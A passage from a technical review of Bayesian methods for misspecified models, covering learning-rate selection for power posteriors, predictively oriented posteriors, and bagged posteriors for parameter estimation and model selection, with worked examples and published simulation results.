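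Predictive performance is a poor guide to choosing η. In a normal model with known variance 1 and a flat prior, the prediction for the next observation has variance 1 + 1/(nη) after n observations. With 1,000 observations, cutting η from 1 to 0.1 raises that variance only from 1.001 to 1.01. If the real variance is 25, both predictions are far too confident. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* proves that in large samples, every η within a fixed range gives practically the same predictions, whether or not the model is correct. The choice can matter in small samples, but in the paper's small-sample tests, cross-validation, which scores predictions for data left out of the fit, mostly gave an η of zero or infinity.

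The theorem also covers powers that shrink as the sample grows, provided that nη grows without limit. Coarsening falls just outside the theorem because nζ levels off at α. This makes little difference in the normal example, where the predictive variance never falls below 1.0008 with α = 1,250. Coarsening affects predictions more when it changes the choice between models.

One might hope to learn η like any other parameter, by giving it a prior. But rescaling the powered likelihood into a proper probability distribution only produces a new model with one more parameter, and Miller and Dunson do not expect that model to be robust. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, use held-out data instead. They fit the power posterior π_η(θ | y) to one part of the data, y, and score each η on the other part, z₁, …, z_J, in one of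 two ways:

$$\text{pooled: } \int \prod_{j=1}^{J} p(z_j;\theta)\,\pi_\eta(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta, \qquad \text{product: } \prod_{j=1}^{J}\int p(z_j;\theta)\,\pi_\eta(\theta\mid y)\,d\theta.$$

Multiplying either score by a prior for η gives a posterior for η.

The pooled score is for estimating parameters. With many held-out observations, it becomes proportional to the density that the power posterior assigns to the pseudo-true parameter θ\*, so it is higher for values of η whose posteriors cover θ\*. Some uncertainty about η remains even with unlimited held-out data, because there is only one θ\*.

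The product score is designed for prediction and usually selects a single η. In a simple normal model, Lee and colleagues show that this value can be infinite, which means predicting from the best estimate alone, or zero, which means ignoring the fitted data. They reply to the theorem on prediction that it lets the fitted dataset grow, whereas they keep that dataset fixed and let the held-out dataset grow. This makes small differences between learning rates detectable, but the differences are still small when the fitted dataset is large.

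Lee and colleagues can also infer a second parameter that reduces the influence of improbable observations. Unlike a power alone, this helps with outliers. But we cannot use held-out data to detect an error that affects all the data. If a clerk's errors produce 51 percent heads, the held-out data also have 51 percent heads, and both scores improve when η brings the posterior close to that figure. Coarsening would keep a fair coin plausible here, but only because the experimenters supplied a tolerance.

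Another recent proposal, by Zafar and Nicholls, chooses η with a posterior predictive check. The analyst simulates new data from the fitted model, compares their log-likelihood with that of the real data, and takes the smallest η for which the real data do not look unusually improbable. Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proves that this method cannot work for ordinary linear regression with normal errors and a standard uninformative prior.

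If the error variance is known, the check gives the same result for every η. The power η changes the posterior's width but not its centre, so the real data stay the same distance from the fitted line. The simulated data's scatter around their own line does not depend on η either. If the variance is unknown, the result depends only on η, the sample size and the number of coefficients. The choice of η is therefore settled before any data arrive, and it is usually the smallest value on the analyst's list. In Le's simulations with 80 observations, the 90 percent prediction intervals covered 97 to 99 percent of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from held-out selection. The proof does not extend to informative priors or other error distributions, and Zafar and Nicholls had tested their rule on a much more complex model of how word meanings change over time.

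### Posteriors built for prediction

McLatchie and colleagues change the objective of inference instead of adjusting a power. The standard posterior minimizes the average misfit of single parameter values, plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. Their *predictively oriented* (PrO) posterior minimizes the misfit of the averaged prediction:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\int p(y_i;\theta)\,dQ(\theta)\;+\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)}{n}.$$

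The only change is that the average over θ is now inside the logarithm. In the earlier example, a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, but the model allows only 50 or 80 percent. The standard posterior eventually puts all its weight on 50 percent. The PrO posterior approaches a weight of two thirds on 50 percent and one third on 80 percent, because this mixture predicts heads exactly 60 percent of the time. A coarsened posterior would reach the same weights only if α were about 8.

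In general, the PrO posterior weights each parameter value by roughly the share of the data that the value explains best. McLatchie and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the PrO posterior predicts better than the standard posterior whenever a mixture of the model's distributions fits reality better than any single one. If the model is correct, the difference in accuracy shrinks towards zero. The PrO posterior's prediction intervals have the right coverage in large samples if some mixture matches reality exactly.

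McLatchie and colleagues tested predictions of redshift, which indicates distance, from the brightness of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars at several wavelengths. The standard posterior's intervals were too narrow at nominal levels above 90 percent, and the PrO posterior's coverage was far better. On 5,988 putts by professional golfers, the PrO posterior for the effect of distance had two peaks, while the standard posterior had one. They suggest that there may be two groups of golfers, though a success curve of the wrong shape might also produce two peaks.

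This kind of uncertainty does not replace a tolerance for corrupted data. In the experiment with 51 percent heads, where an unfair coin can have any probability of heads, the PrO posterior's average probability of heads only has to be 51 percent. The distribution closest to the prior with that average still gives the coin about a one-half probability of being fair, as the prior did, even after a million tosses, so the predictions are right but the experimenters learn almost nothing about whether the coin is fair.

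The PrO posterior is also hard to compute. It has no explicit formula even for simple models, so McLatchie and colleagues approximate it with many interacting copies of the parameters that move step by step towards the solution. They say the method takes a lot of computation, needs careful tuning and, in its basic form, is infeasible for models with many parameters. There is also no simple rule for updating the result when a new observation arrives.

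## Bagging: averaging posteriors over resampled data

Bagging uses the data to estimate how much the posterior would have changed if the analyst had collected a different sample of the same size, and widens the posterior to reflect that variation. Unlike coarsening, it doesn't require a tolerance, which the analyst often has little basis for choosing.

It does so with the *bootstrap*, a standard way of imitating fresh datasets when only one is available. The analyst draws observations at random from the dataset and puts each one back before drawing the next, so some observations appear several times and others not at all. *Bagging*, short for bootstrap aggregating, means repeating a calculation on many such resampled datasets and averaging the results. Applied to a posterior, it has four steps:

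1. Draw M observations with replacement from the n observed ones.
2. Compute the ordinary posterior as if the drawn observations were the data.
3. Repeat both steps B times, usually 50 to 100.
4. Average the B posteriors.

If y\*₍b₎ is the b-th resampled dataset, the *bagged posterior* is

$$\pi^*(\theta \mid y) \approx \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\pi\big(\theta \mid y^*_{(b)}\big).$$

The exact version averages over all nᴹ possible resampled datasets. No new algorithm is necessary, because each term is an ordinary posterior.

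The method began with Waddell, Kishino and Ota (2002) and Douady and colleagues (2003), who used it to infer evolutionary trees but were mainly interested in faster model selection and in comparing Bayesian inference with the bootstrap. Bühlmann (2014) arrived at the idea independently, named it BayesBag and tried it in a few simulations with a normal model. Huggins and Miller worked out the theory, starting in 2019.

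### Where the extra width comes from

To draw a value of θ from the bagged posterior, one can pick a resampled dataset y\* at random and then draw θ from its posterior. Let μ(y\*) and v(y\*) be the mean and variance of that posterior. By the law of total variance, the variance of a two-stage draw is the average variance within the second stage plus the variance of the second stage's mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[v(y^*)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big[\mu(y^*)\big].$$

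The term E[v(y\*)] is the uncertainty implied by the model's assumptions. The term Var[μ(y\*)] measures how much the posterior mean varies across resampled datasets, which depends on the actual scatter of the observations even if the model's assumed scatter is wrong.

The normal model in this example fixes the variance of each observation at 1, but the real variance is 25. With 100 observations, M = 100 and a flat prior, each resampled dataset gives a posterior with variance 1/100. The means of the resampled datasets vary around the original mean with a variance of about 25/100. The bagged posterior's variance is the sum of the two, 0.26, so its standard deviation is 0.51. This is close to the estimate's real standard error of 0.5, while the standard posterior's standard deviation is 0.1. When Huggins and Miller applied bagging to their six simulated datasets, all six bagged intervals contained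 the true mean, compared with one of the six standard intervals.

The same addition works in general for large samples. The posterior from M resampled observations has variance J⁻¹/M, and its mean varies across resamples with the sandwich variance for M observations, J⁻¹IJ⁻¹/M. Huggins and Miller prove that the bagged posterior approaches a normal distribution with the same centre as the standard posterior and variance

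$$\frac{J^{-1} + J^{-1} I J^{-1}}{M}.$$

The conditions are essentially those Kleijn and van der Vaart needed for the standard posterior. With M = n, this variance is always larger than the sandwich variance of the estimate, so in large samples the intervals for the pseudo-true parameter are never too narrow.

A power posterior cannot match this in models with several parameters. Raising the likelihood to a power η changes the posterior variance from J⁻¹/n to J⁻¹/(nη), which scales it by the same factor in every direction. If the model understates the variation of one parameter's estimate and gets another's right, no single η gives both the right variance. Bagging adds to each parameter's posterior variance the variation in that parameter's estimate across the resampled datasets.

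An analyst could also estimate J and I directly and replace the posterior with a normal distribution that has the sandwich variance, as the econometrician Ulrich Müller proposed in 2013. Huggins and Miller object that this requires enough data to estimate the sandwich variance well and to make the posterior nearly normal, and that Bayesian inference may add little with that much data. Bagging keeps the prior and can produce posteriors that are skewed or have several peaks.

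### How many observations to draw

Write σ² for J⁻¹ and s² for J⁻¹IJ⁻¹. A well-calibrated posterior has variance s²/n. Setting the bagged variance (σ² + s²)/M equal to this and solving for M gives

$$M = \left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}\right) n.$$

If the model is right, σ² = s² and the correct choice is M = 2n. If the model badly understates the variation in the data, σ²/s² is close to zero and M should be barely above n, as in the example, where it is 104. If the model overstates the variation, M should exceed 2n. When the model fixes the variance at 25 and the real variance is 1, the formula gives 26n, or 2,600 draws from 100 observations. The larger resampled datasets make each posterior narrower, which offsets the excess width from the model.

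Huggins and Miller recommend M = n as the safe default. When the model is right, this choice doubles the variance, so a 95 percent interval contains the true value about 99.4 percent of the time. Using M = 2n is riskier when the model is wrong. In the example, the bagged standard deviation would be 0.36 instead of the required 0.5, and the 95 percent interval would contain the true mean 84 percent of the time. A weakness of M = n is that it can only widen the standard posterior, even when that posterior is already too wide.

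An analyst can estimate the best M by running the method once with M = n. Let v be the variance of the standard posterior and v\* that of the bagged one. Then v estimates σ²/n, the difference v\* − v estimates s²/n, and the formula becomes

$$\hat M = \frac{v^*}{v^* - v}\,n.$$

With v = 0.01 and v\* = 0.26, this again gives 104. If M̂ is far from n, the analyst repeats the bagging with resamples of size M̂. If several quantities matter, each has its own M̂, and the smallest is the cautious choice. In small samples the prior can keep the posterior means from varying much across resamples, which makes v\* − v misleadingly small and M̂ too large. Huggins and Miller therefore also derive a version that corrects for the prior.

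The same estimate measures how badly the model and the data disagree. Huggins and Miller define the *mismatch index* as

$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{2n}{\hat M} - 1 = 1 - \frac{2v}{v^*},$$

which in large samples equals (s² − σ²)/(s² + σ²). It is near 0 when the standard posterior has the right width, positive when that posterior is too narrow and negative when it is too wide. In the example it is 0.92, close to its maximum of 1. If the bagged variance comes out smaller than the standard one, M̂ is negative and the index has no value. The version that corrects for the prior also has no value when the variance it calls for is too large relative to the prior's. A missing value is a warning that either the mismatch is severe or the posterior is far from normal, for example because it has several peaks.

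Huggins and Miller tested the index on linear regressions with ten explanatory variables and 50 observations. It clustered near 0 when the model and prior suited the data. It was undefined when the real relationship was cubic, and also for many datasets in which the likelihood was right but the prior pulled the coefficients too strongly towards zero. The index can therefore indicate a problem without showing whether the likelihood or the prior is the cause.

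The index can be near 0 even when the model estimates the wrong quantity. For the coin whose corrupted records show 51 percent heads, the posterior has exactly the right width around 51 percent, so the index is close to 0 however many tosses there are.

### Would a second dataset agree?

Calibration for the pseudo-true parameter matters only to people who want to know that parameter, and Andrews and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that everyone should. Huggins and Miller therefore propose a test that does not require naming the target. Suppose two teams collect independent datasets from the same process and each computes a valid 95 percent interval for the same quantity. Both intervals contain that quantity with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and whenever they both contain it, they overlap. Two valid intervals must therefore overlap with probability at least 0.9025, whatever the quantity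 is.

In the normal example, the difference between the two estimates has standard deviation √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71. Each standard interval extends 0.196 to either side of its estimate, so the two overlap only when the estimates are within 0.392 of each other, which has probability 0.42. Two teams with the same model and the same kind of data would therefore publish intervals that do not overlap with probability 0.58. Larger samples do not reduce this probability, because the intervals shrink as fast as the differences between estimates.

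The table shows what the large-sample formulas give for 100 observations with a real variance of 25.

| Variance fixed in the model | Posterior | Standard deviation | 95% interval contains the true mean | Two intervals overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (wrong) | Standard | 0.10 | 30% | 0.42 |
| 1 (wrong) | Bagged, M = 100 | 0.51 | 95% | 0.995 |
| 1 (wrong) | Bagged, M = 200 | 0.36 | 84% | 0.95 |
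| 25 (right) | Standard | 0.50 | 95% | 0.994 |
| 25 (right) | Bagged, M = 100 | 0.71 | 99.4% | above 0.999 |
| 25 (right) | Bagged, M = 200 | 0.50 | 95% | 0.994 |

Huggins and Miller prove that, in large samples, bagged 95 percent intervals overlap with probability at least 0.95 for any M up to 2n. For the standard posterior, this probability can approach zero as the number of parameters grows.

The criterion is necessary for valid intervals but not sufficient. A method that always reported the same interval, regardless of the data, would pass every time. Intervals that are too narrow can also pass. In the row with a wrong model and M = 200, the intervals overlap often enough but contain the true mean only 84 percent of the time.

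### The argument from Jeffrey's rule

Bagging averages posteriors over datasets that nobody observed, so ordinary conditioning does not justify it. Huggins and Miller instead justify it with Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule for updating on partial information that Miller and Dunson also invoked for coarsening. Suppose a smudged label leaves a doctor 70 percent sure that a test result was positive. Under Jeffrey's rule, the doctor calculates the probability of disease given a positive result and given a negative one, then averages the two with weights 0.7 and 0.3.

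The argument for bagging puts a whole dataset in the place of the test result. If an analyst learned the true distribution p₀ of datasets of size n, but saw no particular dataset, Jeffrey's rule would give

$$q(\theta) = \int \pi(\theta \mid y)\,p_0(y)\,dy,$$

the average of the posteriors that such datasets would produce. The analyst does not know p₀, but the observed data provide an estimate of it, in which each observation has probability 1/n. Drawing datasets of size n from this estimate is the same as resampling with replacement, so the result is the bagged posterior with M = n.

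The derivation does not support other values of M. It also has the odd consequence that q(θ) would have positive width even for someone who knew p₀ and could calculate the pseudo-true parameter exactly. The distribution q(θ) describes the range of conclusions that analysts with n observations each would reach, which suits the goal of reproducibility. It is less convincing as an account of what one analyst should believe after seeing one dataset.

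### Tests on simulated and real data

Huggins and Miller tested reproducibility by fitting linear regressions to data in which the outcome depended on the cubes of the explanatory variables. They generated 100 pairs of datasets and checked, at 100 test points, how often the intervals for the predicted value from the two datasets overlapped. The bagged intervals overlapped often enough to meet the criterion at every test point. The standard intervals often did not, and at high confidence levels they could miss it at every point. These failures became more common when the number of variables grew along with the sample, but not when only the sample grew.

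They also compared predictions by the log predictive density, the logarithm of the probability density that a method gives to new data. An advantage of 1 means the density is about 2.7 times as high. With the cubic data, bagging beat the standard posterior by between 0.2 and nearly 10. With linear data, the standard posterior was sometimes better, by about 0.2 or less.

The earlier tests with 50 observations compared the errors of the estimated coefficients. Bagging did as well as the standard posterior or better in almost every setting, and it helped most when the prior was much too strong. But when the explanatory variables were strongly correlated, the bagged estimates had a noticeably larger squared error. The bagged posterior still gave a higher density to the best coefficients, so Huggins and Miller describe it as better calibrated but slightly more biased. The bias probably arises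 because a resampled dataset repeats some observations and omits others, so it contains less information for telling correlated variables apart and the prior has more influence.

Huggins and Miller's largest test on real data used 100 characteristics of each of 1,994 communities in the United States to predict the number of violent crimes per 100,000 people. The model was a Poisson regression, which assumes that a count's variance equals its mean, with a prior under which most characteristics have little effect. They used 50 resampled datasets, each as large as the original (M = n), and 25 gave nearly identical results. To measure overlap, they set aside a fifth of the communities, split the rest into two halves, compared the intervals from each half, and repeated this 50 times. At the 80, 90 and 95 percent levels, the standard posterior fell below the required overlap in the vast majority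 of repetitions, while the bagged posterior exceeded it in all of them.

Bagging also predicted better, with an average log predictive density of −4.3 against −5.4, so it assigned roughly three times the density to the real crime figures. It changed some conclusions too. The standard posterior for the effect of upper-quartile rent was symmetric and lay below zero, which suggests a clear negative effect, but the bagged posterior had a sharp peak at zero and a long tail below it. For the percentages of Asian and Hispanic residents, the bagged posteriors had several peaks and much more weight near zero. Merely widening the standard posteriors would not have revealed these differences.

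Bagging made little difference on four cancer datasets with 54 to 102 samples and thousands of gene measurements each. The mismatch index, calculated for the overall size of the coefficients, was below 0.1, so Huggins and Miller set M = 2n. The average log predictive density rose by 0.018 on the colon cancer data and fell by 0.007 on the ovarian cancer data, and the other two differences were not statistically significant.

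### Cost and faster versions

Bagging multiplies the computation by the number of resampled datasets. The B posteriors do not depend on one another, so an analyst with enough processors can compute them all at once. For models that require Markov chain Monte Carlo, the usual method of simulating draws from a posterior, Huggins and Miller suggest doing one long run on the original data, then using its draws and settings to start short runs on the resampled datasets. This may still be too slow for large models.

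*Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) replaces each posterior with a variational approximation, the closest match within a simpler family of distributions. The most common family treats all parameters as independent. Such approximations are fast to compute, but they lose the correlations between parameters and tend to be too narrow. Averaging them over resampled datasets restores the correlations, because the centres for correlated parameters move together from one dataset to the next. In large samples, when the model is right and M = n, the correlation terms are correct and the variances are doubled, so halving the variances recovers the correct posterior. In a test with two correlated means, 30 resampled datasets were enough to match the exact posterior closely, even with only 50 observations.

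Fan and colleagues also applied the method to small neural networks that assumed normal errors when the real errors had heavier tails. With ten resampled datasets and M = 2n, the coverage of 95 percent prediction intervals rose from around 93 percent to between 94.6 and 95.7 percent. They measured coverage on the data used for fitting, so the figures are weak evidence of coverage on new cases.

*Bagged Martingale Posteriors* (Wang, Fong and Frazier, 2026) extends bagging to a method that has no likelihood or prior. A martingale posterior starts from a rule for predicting the next observation. The analyst uses this rule to simulate a long run of future observations, calculates the quantity of interest from the real and simulated data together, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results measures the uncertainty. If the rule generates data with half the real variance, a 95 percent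 interval for a mean contains the true value only about 83 percent of the time in large samples. Bagging, which starts the simulations from resampled datasets, raises this to about 98 percent.

This form of bagging needs no extra simulation. Wang and colleagues made 20 runs from each of 50 resampled datasets instead of 1,000 runs from the original data. In a regression with 200 coefficients and a prior that favours few nonzero effects, their method took 28 seconds, and ordinary bagging took about 23 minutes.

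### What bagging does not correct

In large samples the bagged posterior has the same centre as the standard one, so it is also centred on the wrong value if the pseudo-true parameter is not what the analyst wanted to know. More data narrow the bagged posterior without correcting this error. In the earlier example, a broken instrument moves the pseudo-true mean from 0 to 10. With 100 readings, one of them broken, the bagged posterior is centred at 10 with a standard deviation of about 10, so 0 remains plausible. With 10,000 readings, the centre is still 10 but the standard deviation is about 1, so 0 is very implausible.

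Bagging fails in the same way with the corrupted coin. After a million tosses with 51 percent heads, it widens the posterior's standard deviation only from 0.0005 to 0.0007, so the fair-coin value of 0.5 is still 14 standard deviations from the posterior mean. Resampling cannot replace a tolerance here because every resampled dataset comes from the same corrupted records.

The guarantees also depend on large samples and a modest number of parameters. Wang and colleagues tested ordinary bagging on a regression with 250 observations and 200 coefficients, 50 of them nonzero, under a prior that was too narrow for the nonzero ones. Even with the right error distribution, the bagged intervals were 3.8 times as long as the standard ones, whereas doubling the variance would make them only 1.4 times as long. A resampled dataset of 250 draws contains only about 158 different observations, fewer than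 the number of coefficients, which probably explains the extra length. Yet the bagged intervals for the nonzero coefficients contained the true value 91.5 percent of the time, barely more than the standard 90.5 percent. The prior pulls large coefficients towards zero, which shifts the centres of their intervals, and lengthening the intervals only partly corrects for that. Bagging helped more when the noise varied between observations in a way the model did not allow for, raising coverage from 79 to 92 percent.

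Bias also limited the gains when Wang and colleagues estimated the upper quartile of a skewed distribution with a martingale posterior. With 100 observations, the original intervals contained their target about a third of the time and the bagged ones 86 percent of the time. On average, the estimates were 0.24 too high before bagging and 0.19 too high after. With 2,000 observations, the bias was about 0.05 and the bagged intervals contained their target 92 percent of the time.

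## Bagging the probabilities of competing models

Many scientific questions are about which of several models is right, such as which evolutionary tree links a group of species or which variables belong in a regression. Bayesian model selection gives each candidate a posterior probability. When every candidate is wrong, these probabilities tend to be less trustworthy than estimates made within a single wrong model.

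### Two wrong models that fit equally well

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, consider two models of a fair coin, one with a 0.4 probability of heads and one with 0.6. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 model by 1.5, and every tail divides them by 1.5. With equal priors, the posterior odds are therefore 1.5 raised to the power (heads − tails), rather than settling at even odds, as one might hope when the models are equally wrong.

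That difference is zero on average, but its typical size after n tosses is √n. After 1,000 tosses it is about 32, which gives odds of roughly 400,000 to 1 for one of the models. After a million tosses it is about 1,000, and the odds are about 10¹⁷⁶ to 1. Yang and Zhu calculate that both models keep a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 in 27 percent of datasets with 1,000 tosses and in 0.9 percent of those with a million. In the limit, one model gets all the probability, and it is equally likely to be either one.

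The same random surplus of heads causes much less trouble in estimation. If the model allows any probability of heads between 0 and 1, the surplus moves the estimate by about 0.5/√n, which is also about the width of the posterior. If the only candidates are 0.4 and 0.6, there are no nearby values, so the surplus moves nearly all the posterior probability from one to the other. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) discusses a similar pair, 0.2 and 0.8, and notes that the problem goes away if the model also includes every value in between.

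The instability requires models that make different predictions. Suppose the data are centred on zero and the two hypotheses are a negative mean and a positive mean. Under the best version of each, the mean is practically zero. The probability of each hypothesis still varies from dataset to dataset, but Yang and Zhu consider this less serious because the estimates show that the two models agree.

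Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause the same problem in finite samples. If the candidates are 0.42 and 0.6, the first is closer to the truth and eventually gets nearly all the probability. But with 1,000 tosses, the worse model gets a probability above 0.99 in 14.8 percent of datasets. This happens in more than 1 percent of datasets at every sample size from 36 to 11,611. If both candidates are on the same side of the truth, as 0.4 and 0.42 are, the better one gets nearly all the probability without this reversal.

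Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found such overconfidence in published research. In a comparison of nine versions of a standard macroeconomic model, one version had a probability of 0.99. They resampled the data 1,000 times, in blocks to preserve the order of events. In 35 percent of the resampled datasets, one version had a probability above 0.99, but which of five versions it was depended on the dataset. In a study of how the brain processes speech, the published probability that sound enters the network only through one particular region was 1.00, but a noticeable share of resampled datasets gave conclusive support to a different region.

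They also derived the variance of the log ratio between two linear regressions across repeated datasets. This variance increases with the distance between the models' best predictions, the amount of flexibility they don't share, and the ratio of the real noise to the noise they assume. A few very different models are therefore a riskier set of candidates than many overlapping ones.

### The theorem

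Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, apply bagging to this problem by averaging each model's probability over resampled datasets. Their theorem concerns two models whose difference in fit is comparable to its random variation. Let η be the expected log-likelihood ratio in favour of model 1, divided by its standard deviation. If η approaches a fixed value as n grows, M/n approaches a constant c, and M grows faster than √n, then under mild conditions

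- the standard posterior probability of model 1 approaches 1 in a fraction Φ(η) of datasets and 0 in the rest;
- the bagged probability approaches Φ(√c · W), where W is normally distributed with mean η and variance 1.

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. When the models are equally good, η = 0 and Φ(η) = 1/2, which is the coin toss described above.

The second result follows from a short calculation. Let L be the log-likelihood ratio in the observed data and σ its standard deviation per observation. In a resampled dataset of size M, the ratio has mean (M/n)L and standard deviation σ√M. If M is large, nearly every resampled dataset gives model 1 a probability close to 0 or 1, so the average is roughly the share of resampled datasets that model 1 wins:

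$$\pi^*(\text{model 1} \mid y) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{(M/n)\,L}{\sigma\sqrt{M}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{M}{n}}\cdot\frac{L}{\sigma\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

The fraction L/(σ√n), called W in the theorem, is the observed ratio measured in standard deviations. The standard posterior exponentiates L, which has a typical size of √n, whereas bagging first divides L by that size.

Suppose 1,000 tosses give 520 heads. A fair coin gives a split at least this uneven in about a fifth of datasets of this size. The standard odds in favour of 0.6 over 0.4 are 11 million to 1. The bagged probability of 0.6 is about 0.90 with M = n and 0.70 with M = 178. With 480 heads, the standard odds are 11 million to 1 in favour of 0.4, while the bagged probabilities of 0.6 are 0.10 and 0.30.

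If the models are equally good and M = n, the bagged probability is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, because Φ turns a standard normal variable into a uniform one. If M grows more slowly than n, then c = 0 and the bagged probability tends to one half. Huggins and Miller point out that this happens for any prior that gives both models some probability, so it is not a return to the prior. They extend the theorem to more than two models and, for exact ties, to models with free parameters.

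### Choosing the size of the resampled datasets

Huggins and Miller recommend M = n^0.95 as a default and M = n^0.75 when serious misspecification is likely and there is enough data. For n = 10,000, these are about 6,300 and 1,000. The table shows the consequences for 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, with the bagged figures calculated from the large-sample formula.

| Posterior | Candidates 0.4 and 0.6: datasets in which one gets over 95% | Candidates 0.42 and 0.6: median probability of 0.42 | Candidates 0.42 and 0.6: datasets in which 0.6 gets over 90% |
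|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94% | practically 1 | 1.8% |
| Bagged, M = 10,000 | 10% | 0.98 | 0.04% |
| Bagged, M = 6,300 | 4% | 0.95 | 0.01% |
| Bagged, M = 1,000 | almost none | 0.74 | almost none |

In the comparison of 0.42 with 0.6, the better model is ahead by about two standard deviations. When the lead is exactly two standard deviations, Huggins and Miller say that bagging has a less than 7 in 100,000 chance of giving the worse model a probability above 90 percent, but their formula gives about 5 in 10,000. Both figures are far below the standard posterior's chance of about 1 in 50.

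The table also shows why the advice differs from that for parameters, where M should be n or even 2n. A parameter's posterior needs the right width, and with n = 10,000, reducing M from n to 1,000 would make it about three times as wide. A choice between separate models has no width to match, and the aim is to avoid strong support for an arbitrary winner. Such support becomes more common as M grows. With M = 2n and equally good models, one of them would get over 95 percent of the probability in about a quarter of datasets.

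Real evidence accumulates more slowly when M is small. For the median probability of 0.42 to reach 0.99, the analyst needs about 13,000 tosses with M = n, 21,000 with M = n^0.95 and 300,000 with M = n^0.75. The same slowdown occurs when one of the candidates is exactly right, and Huggins and Miller write that it may be a necessary trade-off for stability.

To choose between the two sizes, they compute the mismatch index, with M = n, for a model broad enough to be correct if any candidate is. In variable selection, this is the regression with all the variables. They set M to n^0.95 if the index is below 0.3 or the candidates together have more than n^0.75 parameters, and to n^0.75 otherwise. They call these thresholds rough guidelines. Small resampled datasets each omit many observations, so the analyst may need more datasets. With n = 10,000 and M = 1,000, it takes about 120 datasets to be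 95 percent sure that every observation appears at least once.

### Choosing variables for a regression

Huggins and Miller tested the theory on simulated regressions, with 50 datasets at each of several sample sizes up to 50,000 observations. Each dataset had ten explanatory variables, most of them strongly correlated with their neighbours. The outcome depended only on the cube of variable 5, but the candidate models were linear.

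When the candidate models could include only one variable, both methods selected variable 5. When they could include two, the best linear approximations used the pairs {2, 3} and {7, 8}, which fitted equally well and did not contain variable 5. In large samples, the standard posterior put nearly all its probability on one pair or the other, each about half the time. With M = n or n^0.95, the bagged probabilities of variables 2, 3, 7 and 8 were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. With M = n^0.75, they varied much less, and variables 4, 5 and 6 received more probability because the pairs {4, 5} and {5, 6} fitted only slightly worse than the best two.

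When the outcome really was linear in variable 5, bagging with M = n or n^0.95 gave results similar to the standard posterior. With smaller values of M, the probabilities were closer to the prior. In another simulation, with 20 variables, weakening the correlations made all the methods stable, so there was little instability for bagging to correct.

Huggins and Miller took four real datasets, three about housing or other buildings and one about diabetes, and compared the results from separate parts of each. The bagged probabilities generally varied less from part to part and were closer to those from the full dataset.

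### Reconstructing evolutionary trees

Biologists noticed the problem early. The first Bayesian analysis of an evolutionary tree gave a plausible tree for five great apes a probability of 0.9999, using only 739 positions in the genetic sequence. Yang and Zhu write that most estimated probabilities for groupings of species are now 100 percent, and that researchers commonly report only those below 100 percent. Different models of how sequences evolve can assign probabilities this high to conflicting trees.

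Yang and Zhu reproduced this error in simulations with four species and a known tree, using an analysis that wrongly assumed the same rate of evolution at every position. With 1,000 positions, a wrong tree got a probability above 0.99 in 3.8 percent of datasets. The share rose to 16.6 percent with 10,000 positions, then fell to 9.7 percent with 100,000 and to zero with a million.

Huggins and Miller tested bagging on mitochondrial sequences from 13 whale species and a hippopotamus, using either 10,605 DNA positions or the 3,535 corresponding amino acids. They used four models of DNA evolution and one of amino-acid evolution. For each model, they found the smallest set of trees holding 99 percent of the probability, then measured how much probability two such sets shared. They also split the sequences into halves and compared the results. Bagging used 100 resampled datasets, and the ranges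 in the table are 80 percent intervals for the resulting simulation error. JC is the simplest DNA model, GTR is more flexible, and the mixed model is the most flexible.

| Comparison | Standard | Bagged, M = n | Bagged, M = n^0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JC and GTR | 0% | 38–51% | 38–50% |
| JC and amino acids | 0% | 3–8% | 9–16% |
| Mixed and amino acids | 0% | 14–22% | 22–30% |
| GTR and mixed | 99% | 79–89% | 78–88% |
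| Two halves, JC | 0% | 21–32% | 24–35% |
| Two halves, GTR | 38% | 36–44% | 36–44% |
| Two halves, amino acids | 0% | 0.3–1.5% | 0.9–2.3% |

Bagging removed most of the outright contradictions, although the amino-acid results from the two halves still barely overlapped. Greater overlap could mean that bagging spread the probability over too many trees, so Huggins and Miller checked how much probability fell on the two trees favoured by the standard posterior of the mixed model. With M = n, these trees received between about 20 and 75 percent of the probability under the four DNA models, so those bagged posteriors were still fairly concentrated. The same trees received only 0.3 percent under the amino-acid model. Because nobody knows the true tree for certain, these comparisons measure agreement rather than accuracy.

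The theory behind bagging also assumes independent observations. Time series and spatial data need a different resampling method, such as drawing whole blocks of data, and Huggins and Miller leave the theory for that case to future work.

### Reporting a single winner

Analysts lose much of the stability gained from bagging if they bag the probabilities and then report only the most probable model. Adrian, Soloff and Willett (2024), in *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax*, showed this with a non-Bayesian method for inferring a network of 11 signalling proteins from 759 cells. They removed one cell at a time and checked whether the selected network changed. Without bagging, it changed in 45 percent of cases. When they selected a network on each of 10,000 random subsets of 700 cells and took the most frequent one, it changed in 11 percent. The two leading networks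 were selected in only 9.3 and 8.5 percent of the subsets and differed by a single connection.

The proposed solution is to report every model that would come first after a small change in the averaged weights. This gave 1.6 networks on average, and the reported set shared no networks with the original set in only 0.8 percent of cases. The method guarantees a limit on this kind of instability, even if the true model is not a candidate.

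### When the true model is not a candidate

A bagged probability near one half is a useful warning that the data do not settle which candidate is better. But it does not show whether a better model exists outside the candidates. In the example with 520 heads in 1,000 tosses, the data are 220,000 times as probable under a fair coin as under the 0.6 model, yet the fair coin gets no probability because it is not one of the candidates.

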